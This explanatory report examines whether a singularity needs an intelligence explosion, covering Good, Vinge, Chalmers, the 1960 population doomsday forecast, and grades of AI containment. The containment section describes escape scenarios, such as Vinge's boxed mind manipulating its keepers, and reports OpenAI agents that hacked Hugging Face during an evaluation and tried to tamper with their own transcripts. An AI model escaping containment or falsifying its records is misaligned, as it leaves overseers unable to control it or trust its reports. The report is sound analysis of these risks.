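# Whether a technological singularity needs an intelligence explosion, and what isolating advanced AI would prevent

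## What singularity, intelligence explosion and containment mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technology changes so fast, or in such unfamiliar ways, that past experience no longer helps predict the future. Most accounts of it involve artificial intelligence (AI). In the best-known version, engineers build a machine that designs machines better than they can. That machine designs a better one, which designs a better one again, and human ability soon falls far behind. The statistician I. J. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and in everyday use the term has since become interchangeable with "singularity". Strictly, though, an intelligence explosion is one mechanism that might produce a singularity, which leaves open whether another mechanism could also produce one.

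Many proposals for handling advanced AI rely on isolating it from the internet, from other computers and, in the strictest versions, from everyone except a few supervisors. These measures are meant to stop a system from escaping its laboratory. It is less clear what they would do about an AI that stays inside and produces a drug design or a proof, which people then take out themselves.

### Four senses of "singularity"

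In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993) quoted the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and noted that von Neumann still appeared to mean normal progress, without superhuman minds. Later writers used the word for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, sorted them in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007). For each school he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

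The school of accelerating change, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that better tools make it easier to build better tools, so technological change speeds up, while people keep expecting about as much change as they have already lived through. The school's strong claim is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. The standard example of such a curve is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, according to the encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI.

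Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" differently, for the point where "our models must be discarded". He predicted in 1993 that technology would bring this about within thirty years by producing greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four routes to it: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Yudkowsky called this the event-horizon school. Its strong claim is that nobody can foresee what a smarter mind will do, just as nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing at its level. Vinge thought that speed alone, without superhuman minds, would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

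The third school is Good's, and Yudkowsky counted himself a member. It holds that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence (minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones) before physical limits stop it.

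According to the post for MIRI, the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines and describes the year 2099. The event-horizon school holds that such a description is impossible. The intelligence-explosion school holds that progress will have stopped following the old curve long before then, because the minds driving it will no longer run at the speed of human neurons.

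Economists use "singularity" in a fourth sense, to describe economic growth. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology is about to raise growth sharply. His mechanism depends on how readily firms can replace labour with computers and software, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, capital's share of total income keeps rising as capital improves. The economist Robin Hanson described a typical run of the model in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. The supply of labour stays constant, technical change makes capital 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, so the model includes no machine that gets better at inventing. Nordhaus derived six predictions from the idea, and Hanson reports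 that the data went against four of them. Other growth models have a finite-time singularity, meaning that their equation reaches infinity at a definite date, which exponential growth never does.

### Where the answer is trivial and where it is open

As the philosopher David Chalmers uses the term, a singularity needs an intelligence explosion by definition. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes three senses of the word: a loose one (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a moderate one (an intelligence explosion through Good's recursive mechanism) and a very strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity). Chalmers took the moderate sense to be the core of the term and used it throughout the paper.

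The other senses of "singularity" leave open whether an intelligence explosion is needed. Kurzweil's requires technology to speed up its own development, but human engineers can make that happen by using each generation of technology to build the next, as they did for most of the history of Moore's law. The economists' sense requires only growth, whatever its cause. Vinge's text supports both answers. In one passage "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", so a single superhuman machine would be enough, even if people built it and it never built another. A few pages later the essence is an "intellectual runaway", for which one such machine would not be enough.

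Yudkowsky (2013) later made the same distinction in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, writing that an intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup". He contrasted it with Hanson's model, in which computers run copies of human brains and the world economy comes to double within months. Yudkowsky conceded that this would be startling, but the model includes no agent smarter than any existing human and does not address whether such an agent could invent a smarter one.

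An intelligence explosion could also happen without a singularity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Their definition covers only progress in AI, and they allow that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology as a whole by much, since scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Change outside the AI laboratories could therefore continue at roughly its old pace, at least for a while.

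### A speed test and a control test

A fair comparison of cases needs a definition that doesn't assume whether a singularity requires an intelligence explosion. In this report, a change is singularity-like if it passes a speed test, a control test or both. It passes the speed test if technical progress or world output reaches about ten times its recent pace or more within about a decade. It passes the control test if people lose the practical ability to predict or steer what follows.

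For most of the centuries before 1800, world output grew by a small fraction of 1% a year. In the later twentieth century it grew by roughly 3 or 4% a year. Growth rose at least tenfold, so the Industrial Revolution fails the speed test only because the rise took more than a century. The same proportional rise within a decade today would take growth from about 3% a year to about 30%, and the world economy would then double in less than three years. Hanson's economy of copied brains would easily pass the test.

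Technical progress has no unit as convenient as output, but we can measure its speed by how long a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take. At ten times the pace, it would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues use this measure for AI. They calculate that AI progress could speed up tenfold within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated. This makes two large assumptions, that the returns to research stay at their central estimates and that no other bottleneck emerges. The figure covers AI progress only, so it counts towards the speed test only to the extent that other technology, or the economy, speeds up too.

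Control is harder to judge. A development meets the control test if people who could once halt, correct or redirect it no longer can. Vinge described the extreme case as a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Uncertainty about the future is not enough, because every decade in history would then pass the test. Nobody in 1760 foresaw the world of 1900, and no one directed events in between, but governments passed factory laws, built sewers and regulated railways, and the changes came slowly enough for the laws to catch up, more or less.

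A change can pass one test and fail the other. In a scenario that Yudkowsky called "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and no single AI contributes more than a small fraction of the total. The world economy comes to double in a month to a year, which is far faster than the speed test requires, but the upheaval is slow enough to leave people "some chance to react". Chan and colleagues list a danger that fits the reverse case. AI systems that act against human interests might keep running on computers outside their operators' reach, in networks that are hard to shut down. People could lose control in that way without any rise in world output.

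### Ways in which AI can improve AI

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for the loop in which AI improves AI. The term covers three different activities, although it suggests a single machine improving itself.

Self-modification, the narrowest of these terms, means that a running system changes its own code or weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Yudkowsky's scenario for a full intelligence explosion starts with an AI that rewrites its own software, or else buys or steals access to far more hardware.

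A machine can also design a successor instead of modifying itself. Good and Chalmers reasoned about this case, in which intelligence increases from one generation of machines to the next even if each designer stays the same.

In the case closest to present practice, AI does part of the research and people do the rest. AI systems write code, run experiments and analyse results, which helps the laboratory train a better model sooner. That model then does a larger share of the work. According to Anthropic's own measurements, which Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that its AI did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

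The distinction matters because a rule that forbids an AI to modify itself would still allow the other two activities. A model with frozen weights can still write the training code for the next model. But the loosest form of the loop is so common that its presence alone proves little. Better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, as Chan and colleagues observe, and no explosion followed.

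Whether a loop becomes an explosion depends on how much further gain each round produces. Yudkowsky represents this return with *k*, a symbol from nuclear physics for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If *k* is well below one, each gain produces a smaller gain and the process dies out. If it is slightly above one, growth compounds steadily, as it already does in the world economy. He speaks of an explosion only when *k* is far above one and the gains come back quickly. How quickly they come back depends on what the loop improves. Better software can be used almost at once, but better chips must wait for factories, which is why Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate loops.

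### Grades of containment

Containment is any arrangement meant to keep an AI system from affecting the world except through approved channels. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), divided the task into preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation and protecting the integrity of what testers observe. The second part matters because a system that can falsify the record of its own test has escaped supervision even if it sends nothing outside. Chan and colleagues note that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

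The mildest common arrangement is a sandbox. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces the official American definition, a restricted environment that keeps potentially malicious software away from every system resource except those it is authorised to use. A sandbox lets an AI run programs, which it must do to be useful for most research, while other programs enforce the limits. It is therefore only as secure as that software and the people who configure it allow. The sandboxed machine may well be physically connected to the internet.

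An air-gapped computer or network has no physical connection to anything outside, and data cross the gap only when a person moves them. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives the example of a person carrying a disk across the room. An air gap defeats any attack that needs a live connection, but data still cross it with each disk, because the machine is useless unless somebody brings data in and takes results out.

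A data diode allows some automatic traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *Data Diode* defines it as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. If it points inward, researchers can feed in new data, but nothing can come back through it, including the model's weights, which anyone who has them can use to run a copy. If it points outward, the system can send reports and logs, but nobody outside can send it commands through the same link. An outward diode does not check whether the reports are safe to act on.

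A person who reads the output has to make that check. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed confining superhuman machines by rules or physical means so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought this "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to release. The argument assumes a mind that is much faster than its keepers and wants to get out, so it has less force against a system that lacks either property. Even a perfectly honest machine would leave another difficulty, because cables and diodes can block programs, weights and commands, but only the reader can stop ideas, and the reader's job is to let the useful ones through.

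### The grid and the four questions

Whether an AI system is isolated and whether it improves itself are separate questions. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring air-gapped networks for some automated AI research, to keep weights from leaking and to contain systems that try to escape. Such an air gap does not in itself slow the research behind it. Isolation and self-improvement can each be present or absent, and writers have described all four combinations.

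| | The AI is contained | The AI is not contained |
|---|---|---|
| **AI improves AI** | Automated AI research on an air-gapped network, as Chan and colleagues suggest | An AI that rewrites its own software and acquires hardware, as in Yudkowsky's explosion |
| **AI does not improve AI** | A finished machine in confinement, with people who examine its results, as in Drexler's proposal | An economy that runs on copies of human-level minds, as in Hanson's model |

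The grid is too coarse to show that containment comes in degrees, that an arrangement can fail partway through, or that "AI improves AI" may mean AI does a quarter of the research or all of it. Four questions make these differences clear, and they apply to every case from a 1960 population forecast to the laboratories of 2026.

1. What feeds back into what? People, money, chips, ideas and software can each help to produce more of themselves or of one another, and machine intelligence need not be part of the circle.
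2. Does any system improve itself or its successors, and if so, does it modify itself, design the next system or do a share of the research?
3. What crosses the boundary? The candidates include weights, programs, commands, physical goods and plain text that somebody reads.
4. What limits the speed? Any step that cannot go faster, such as a clinical trial, a training run or a decision that a committee must take, is a bottleneck for the whole process, however quickly the other steps go.

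## The population singularity forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* published a forecast of a singularity that did not involve machines. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the world's population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist who worked on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, and his co-authors were two of his students. When the day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Researchers in Vienna marked it with a "Doomsday Conference" on threats to civilisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

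### The curve and the count

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so each extra fly lowers the growth rate and the population levels off. Von Foerster and his students argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate. They form coalitions, and a big enough coalition plays against nature as if it were a single player, so extra people may leave everyone safer and better fed. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the population. To test the idea, the three collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit was

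N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates deviate from this curve by about 7% on average.

The denominator shrinks to zero as t approaches 2026.87, so N grows without limit. Each doubling takes about half the time remaining before that date. From 1960 the first doubling takes 34 years, the next 17 and the one after that 8, so infinitely many doublings fit before the date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) gives the World Bank's count for the middle of 2023 as 8.06 billion. The formula gives 54 billion for the same time.

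| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | about 3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion |
| mid-2023 | 54 billion | 8.06 billion |

Nobody should have taken the exact day seriously. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen called it a joke in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That range was too narrow because it reflected only the scatter of the estimates around the curve, not the possibility that the curve would stop applying. Von Foerster's paper presented the forecast as a modest extrapolation, only 4% beyond the last observation. That figure is correct in years, but the curve put infinitely many doublings of the population into that 4%, after fewer than five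 between the time of Christ and 1958.

For a while the forecast did well. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) discusses a *Science* essay on the anniversary by the economist Javier Birchenall, who found that the forecast beat conventional projections. Those projections were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to decline around 1993, but *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s.

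Growth rates explain most of the disagreement. In 1963 the formula implied growth of about 1.5% a year. Actual growth peaked that year at about 2.3%, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, so the population moved ahead of the formula's curve just as its growth rate began to fall. Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". By 1977 the formula required growth of 2% a year, more than the actual rate, and the curve started to catch up. It drew level only in the 1990s, so headcounts alone would have made the forecast look good for some thirty years after growth began to slow.

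### More people, more ideas, more people

The 1960 paper was rather vague about how a bigger coalition produces faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He started from the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. A better plough needs only one inventor, however many farmers copy it. If each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast.

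Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that technology limits population. Better methods produce more food, families grow, and the population rises until the average person is no better off than before. Technology therefore determines population size, and since technology improves at a rate proportional to the population, the population's own growth rate is also proportional to its size. This gives dN/dt = cN², where N is the population and c is a constant. The solution is nearly the 1960 curve, with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

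In Kremer's population series, which the economist Brad DeLong summarised in a paper hosted by Equitable Growth, the growth rate rose roughly in line with population. Between the years 1 and 1000, the population grew from 170 million to 265 million, or about 0.04% a year. Between 1500 and 1750, it averaged somewhat under 600 million and grew by about 0.2% a year. From 1900 to 1950, it averaged about 2 billion and grew by nearly 0.7% a year. The early figures are very uncertain, though, and DeLong warned that agreement among the authorities does not make them right.

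Kremer's second test depends less on world population totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another. He found that among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. The comparison covers only a few cases, and the regions also differed in their crops, animals and climate.

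David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the same kind of reasoning to output instead of people. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 with an equation that allows growth to speed up as the economy gets larger. He included random shocks at every moment, so his model gives a range of possible dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047, while von Foerster's gives a single date. Roodman didn't expect infinite output, and took the result as a sign that the model leaves out whatever would stop the process. He also found that the economy had recently grown more slowly than the long-run pattern implied, as one would expect if part of the loop had stopped working.

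### Why some feedback reaches infinity on a date

One equation covers both von Foerster's curve and Kremer's model. Let x be the quantity that grows and c a positive constant:

dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε)

The growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, equals c·x^ε, so ε measures how strongly size affects the growth rate. If ε is zero, the growth rate is the constant c and x grows exponentially as x = x₀e^(ct), where x₀ is the starting value.

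If ε is above zero, divide both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrate from the start:

x₀^(−ε) − x^(−ε) = ε·c·t

As x increases without limit, x^(−ε) shrinks to zero. The left side can then never exceed x₀^(−ε), so x reaches infinity at the finite time

t* = 1 / (ε·c·x₀^ε)

Since c·x₀^ε is the initial growth rate, the time to the singularity is 1 divided by the product of ε and that rate. On the 1960 curve, the growth rate was 1.48% a year and ε was 1/0.99, or about 1.01. That gives 67 years, which again puts the singularity in 2027. If ε had been 0.1, the same growth rate would have put it almost seven centuries away.

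The forecast date is very sensitive to the exponent, which is hard to determine from the data. Yakovenko describes a later study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. The exponents came out at 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, compared with von Foerster's 0.99, so a fairly small change in the exponent corresponds to a twenty-year change in the date.

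The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse objected that von Foerster had chosen an equation bound to produce a doomsday, according to *When Scientists Got the Date of the End of the World Wrong*, in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). He is right about the form of the equation, because any ε above zero produces a date. But the date itself depended on the data, and a fit with a very small ε would have put doomsday thousands of years away.

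Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), gives the example dx/dt = x·log x. The proportional growth rate keeps rising, but too slowly for x to become infinite in a finite time. Whether such an equation has a singularity can be tested by adding up the time that each small increase in x takes, all the way to infinity. There is a singularity only if the total is finite.

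### The time around the loop

These equations treat feedback as instantaneous, but real loops take time. A child has to grow up before having children or ideas, and an invention has to spread before it feeds anyone. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the loop the generation time. He worked out its effect for AI systems that help build their successors, but the mathematics applies to any loop that proceeds in rounds.

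Suppose each round takes a year. Only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so x is still finite on that date. This holds even if every round multiplies x by a larger factor than the last. A singularity needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of a year, six months, three months and so on all fit within two years. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length grows without limit, so x remains finite on every date.

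Ord proves that growth in such a loop can be singular only if the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite time and the gains add up to more than any finite amount. Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, no singularity occurs, even when each round multiplies x by 2^x. If it takes slightly less, 1/n^1.01 of a year, a singularity occurs even when the nth round adds only 1/n to x.

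Human population could not have reached a true singularity, however large families became, because the generation time cannot fall below the age at which people can have children. The smooth curve was a good approximation while doublings took much longer than a generation. In 1700 the formula gave a doubling time of about 165 years, so the delay between generations hardly mattered. By 1977 the formula's doubling time had fallen to 25 years, roughly one generation, and from about May 2025 it was shorter than a pregnancy.

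### How the loop broke

The loop failed long before it reached any biological limit. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). IBTimes UK lists the usual explanations: easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities.

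In Kremer's terms, people kept having ideas that increased food production, but families stopped using the extra food to raise more children and became richer instead. That change alone removed the singularity, because the growth rate no longer rose with population. The United Nations now projects that the world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

Von Foerster and his students proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would cut the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, therefore reads their paper as a tongue-in-cheek argument that societies can regulate themselves. The group defended its mathematics in earnest when demographers attacked it, but the forecast was always conditional, and the condition stopped holding. Birth rates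 fell without a central peoplo-stat. Some governments intervened, sometimes brutally, as with forced sterilisation in South Asia and China's one-child policy, but birth rates also fell in countries that had no such policies.

Birchenall argues that von Foerster mistook a passing demographic phase for a universal law, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*. The historical data support him. Yakovenko finds that von Foerster's curve fits well only from about 1700 to 2000 and that the population grew much more slowly before 1700, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. But he then extends a curve of his own, which predicts a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The population is already at about that level and still growing.

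The forecast did not require an intelligence explosion. An increase in the number of human minds was enough to make the growth rate rise for centuries, without anyone becoming more intelligent or any system improving itself or designing a successor. Isolating a machine would have changed nothing, since the feedback loop consisted of ordinary births, harvests and inventions. The loop was also slow by the standard of the speed test. Even if the formula had held and output had kept pace with population, growth would not have reached ten times its pace of a decade earlier until late 2025. The actual change also fails the control test, because people altered its course by having smaller families.

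Machines might replace the failed link. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggested that AI could revive the old trend by turning money into researchers, without waiting for people to have more children.

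## The classic argument for an intelligence explosion, from Good to Chalmers

In Good's loop, an intelligent machine designs a more intelligent one, so the loop depends on how capable the minds are rather than how many there are, as in the population loop. According to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the computing pioneer Alan Turing already expected in 1951 that machines, once they could think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". By 1959 Good was writing about using a capable enough machine to design a better one.

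### Good's argument and its proviso

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes how the first such machine might come about. Engineers would start by building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. They could then probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the cost, and the equivalent of a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development of science to follow, meaning one far faster than ever before. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

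Good also considered that a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, he saw specially bred human geniuses as the main hope for explosive progress.

Good gave the famous version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how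 to keep it under control".

Most quotations leave out that proviso, according to a Gizmodo article, and the quotation in Chalmers's paper also ends just before it. With the proviso, the sentence describes a benefit that depends on control. The proviso is awkward because people would be learning how to control the machine from the machine itself, and would need some reason to trust its answer. It also applies to the first machine, before any explosion has begun, so the problem of control would arise even if that machine never designed another.

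Good defined the first ultraintelligent machine as far above human ability. If people could build it directly, it would surpass human intelligence without any loop of machines designing better machines. The loop matters more if the first machine is only slightly better than the best human designer, which is the case Chalmers started from.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers distinguished three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

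1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought years was a reasonable guess for the later steps.

Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include wars, energy shortages, bans and lack of interest. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion almost true by definition. He thought motives were the most likely obstacle, but he had some doubts about bans. When he discussed the subject at the US military academy at West Point,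 the consensus was that the American government would not stop the research, because it would fear a foreign power getting there first.

Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation to support the first premise. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that the simulation would count as AI. He also argued that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers who can plan should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if evolution produces intelligence only by extraordinary luck, anyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it happened. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role for this reason and because of doubts about how complex an artificial version would have to be.

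The second premise depends on an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, and brain emulation is extendible only up to a point, since a more accurate copy of a brain is still only as clever as the original. Machine learning is a better candidate, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that a small extension is enough, because the method only has to take systems from human level to somewhat above it.

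The third premise contains Good's loop. Let AI₀ be the designer of the first AI+, AI₁ that first AI+, and δ the ratio of AI₁'s ability to AI₀'s. Chalmers then assumed what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If AI₁ is δ times as capable as AI₀, the best system it can design is at least δ times as capable as AI₀'s best design. But AI₀'s best design is at least as good as AI₁ itself, so AI₁ can produce an AI₂ that is at least δ times as capable as AI₁. After n generations,

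G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ · G(AI₀)

where G measures the ability in question. If each generation gains 10%, it takes 49 generations to reach a hundred times the starting level. If the gains shrink by half each time, to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the whole infinite series ends up only about 21% above the start.

Chalmers needed the thesis to hold for only one type of system, over enough generations. G could be programming ability rather than general intelligence, if better programmers can write better programmers and if programming ability brings other important abilities with it. Without those other abilities, the result could be an explosion in software with little effect on science or war, which Chalmers called a correlation obstacle.

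### Designing a successor is enough

Since each of Chalmers's systems designs the next, none of the steps needs self-modification. The loop has to repeat only in the last one.

| Step | Who can take it | Self-modification | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| To AI | Human engineers | Not needed | Not needed |
| From AI to AI+ | Human engineers, with or without help from AI | Not needed | Not needed |
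| From AI+ to AI++ | Each AI+ designs its successor | Not needed | Needed, unless one design covers the whole distance |

A ban on using AI to design AI would remove the mechanism behind the third premise, though human engineers might still try to continue without AI. Chalmers noted that the loop could in principle start below human level, with a limited program that is good at improving itself or designing other programs. He knew of no clear example apart from people.

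### Whether the gains continue

In 2012 Chalmers regretted that none of the commentators had examined the proportionality thesis, because he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it. He also repeated a parody by a teacher in one of his audiences, who defined a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as Good's, but a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. Good's argument therefore needs some fact about machine design that does not hold for teaching.

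Chalmers's one piece of evidence was that Turing, whose ability was only fairly slightly above an average person's, designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. If the argument is restated in terms of design ability alone, it is doubtful that Turing's advantage was small, or that his computers could design anything. The example therefore fails to support the thesis, though the thesis could still be true.

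Thorstad's main objections concern growth. He compared research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. Each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more people and money. Thorstad argued that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

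But the history of Moore's law can also support the argument for an explosion. Progress stayed exponential for decades, even as ideas became much harder to find, because research effort grew fast enough to compensate. AI could supply that effort by running more researchers at higher speeds. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth, including Roodman's, already include falling research productivity. The growing difficulty of finding ideas stops the loop only if it outpaces the effort that each generation adds.

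Bottlenecks raise a different problem, which Thorstad explains with an algorithm. If nine-tenths of its running time can shrink to nothing and the rest can't shrink, the algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. Chalmers's own illustration shows how much this matters. In it, a machine needs two years to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. If this pattern continued, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, because the design times shorten in the way Ord's result requires. Chalmers accepted that physics would eventually stop the process.

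A limit on speed would make little difference. Suppose machines can become a thousand times as fast as the first designer and no faster. The 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain would still take only about four years and a month, because each of the last 39 would take less than a day. But this estimate leaves no time for training models or making chips. If training or manufacturing adds a fixed three months to each generation, the total rises to about sixteen years. That is still "soon after" by Chalmers's standard of decades, but much slower than the explosion Good had in mind.

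Thorstad's third objection is about physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, faster circuits tend to overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agreed that limits exist, but saw no reason to think that evolution had come close to them in producing the human brain. Both could be right, since minds far beyond ours may be physically possible even if each step towards them is slow and expensive.

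### Felten and the chess ratings

The computer scientist Ed Felten raised a different objection in January 2018, in a series of posts on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs have Elo ratings, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. For more than thirty years, the ratings of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If machine design works like chess, exponentially more intelligence will produce only linear improvements in design. Felten put this in an equation:

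dI/dt = c·log I

Here I is machine intelligence, t is time and c is a constant. To double its rate of improvement, a machine would have to square its intelligence. Intelligence would then grow roughly like t·log t, which is only slightly faster than linearly and far from an explosion.

CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports an objection from some readers that a straight line in Elo points is really exponential growth in quality. The Elo scale partly supports them, since each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. Chalmers had already noticed that if the argument for an explosion works with one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail with another, such as the logarithm of the first. Felten conceded in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* that putting numbers on intelligence is "fraught with complexity".

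The shape of a chess curve therefore can't settle the matter. Measuring how much sooner a more capable designer produces the next system would give better evidence, and AI laboratories have begun to do this. Felten found diminishing returns in machine design very plausible, but he said that nobody could know for sure and did not claim to have refuted Good. His argument is enough to reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and it leaves the burden of proof on those who expect one.

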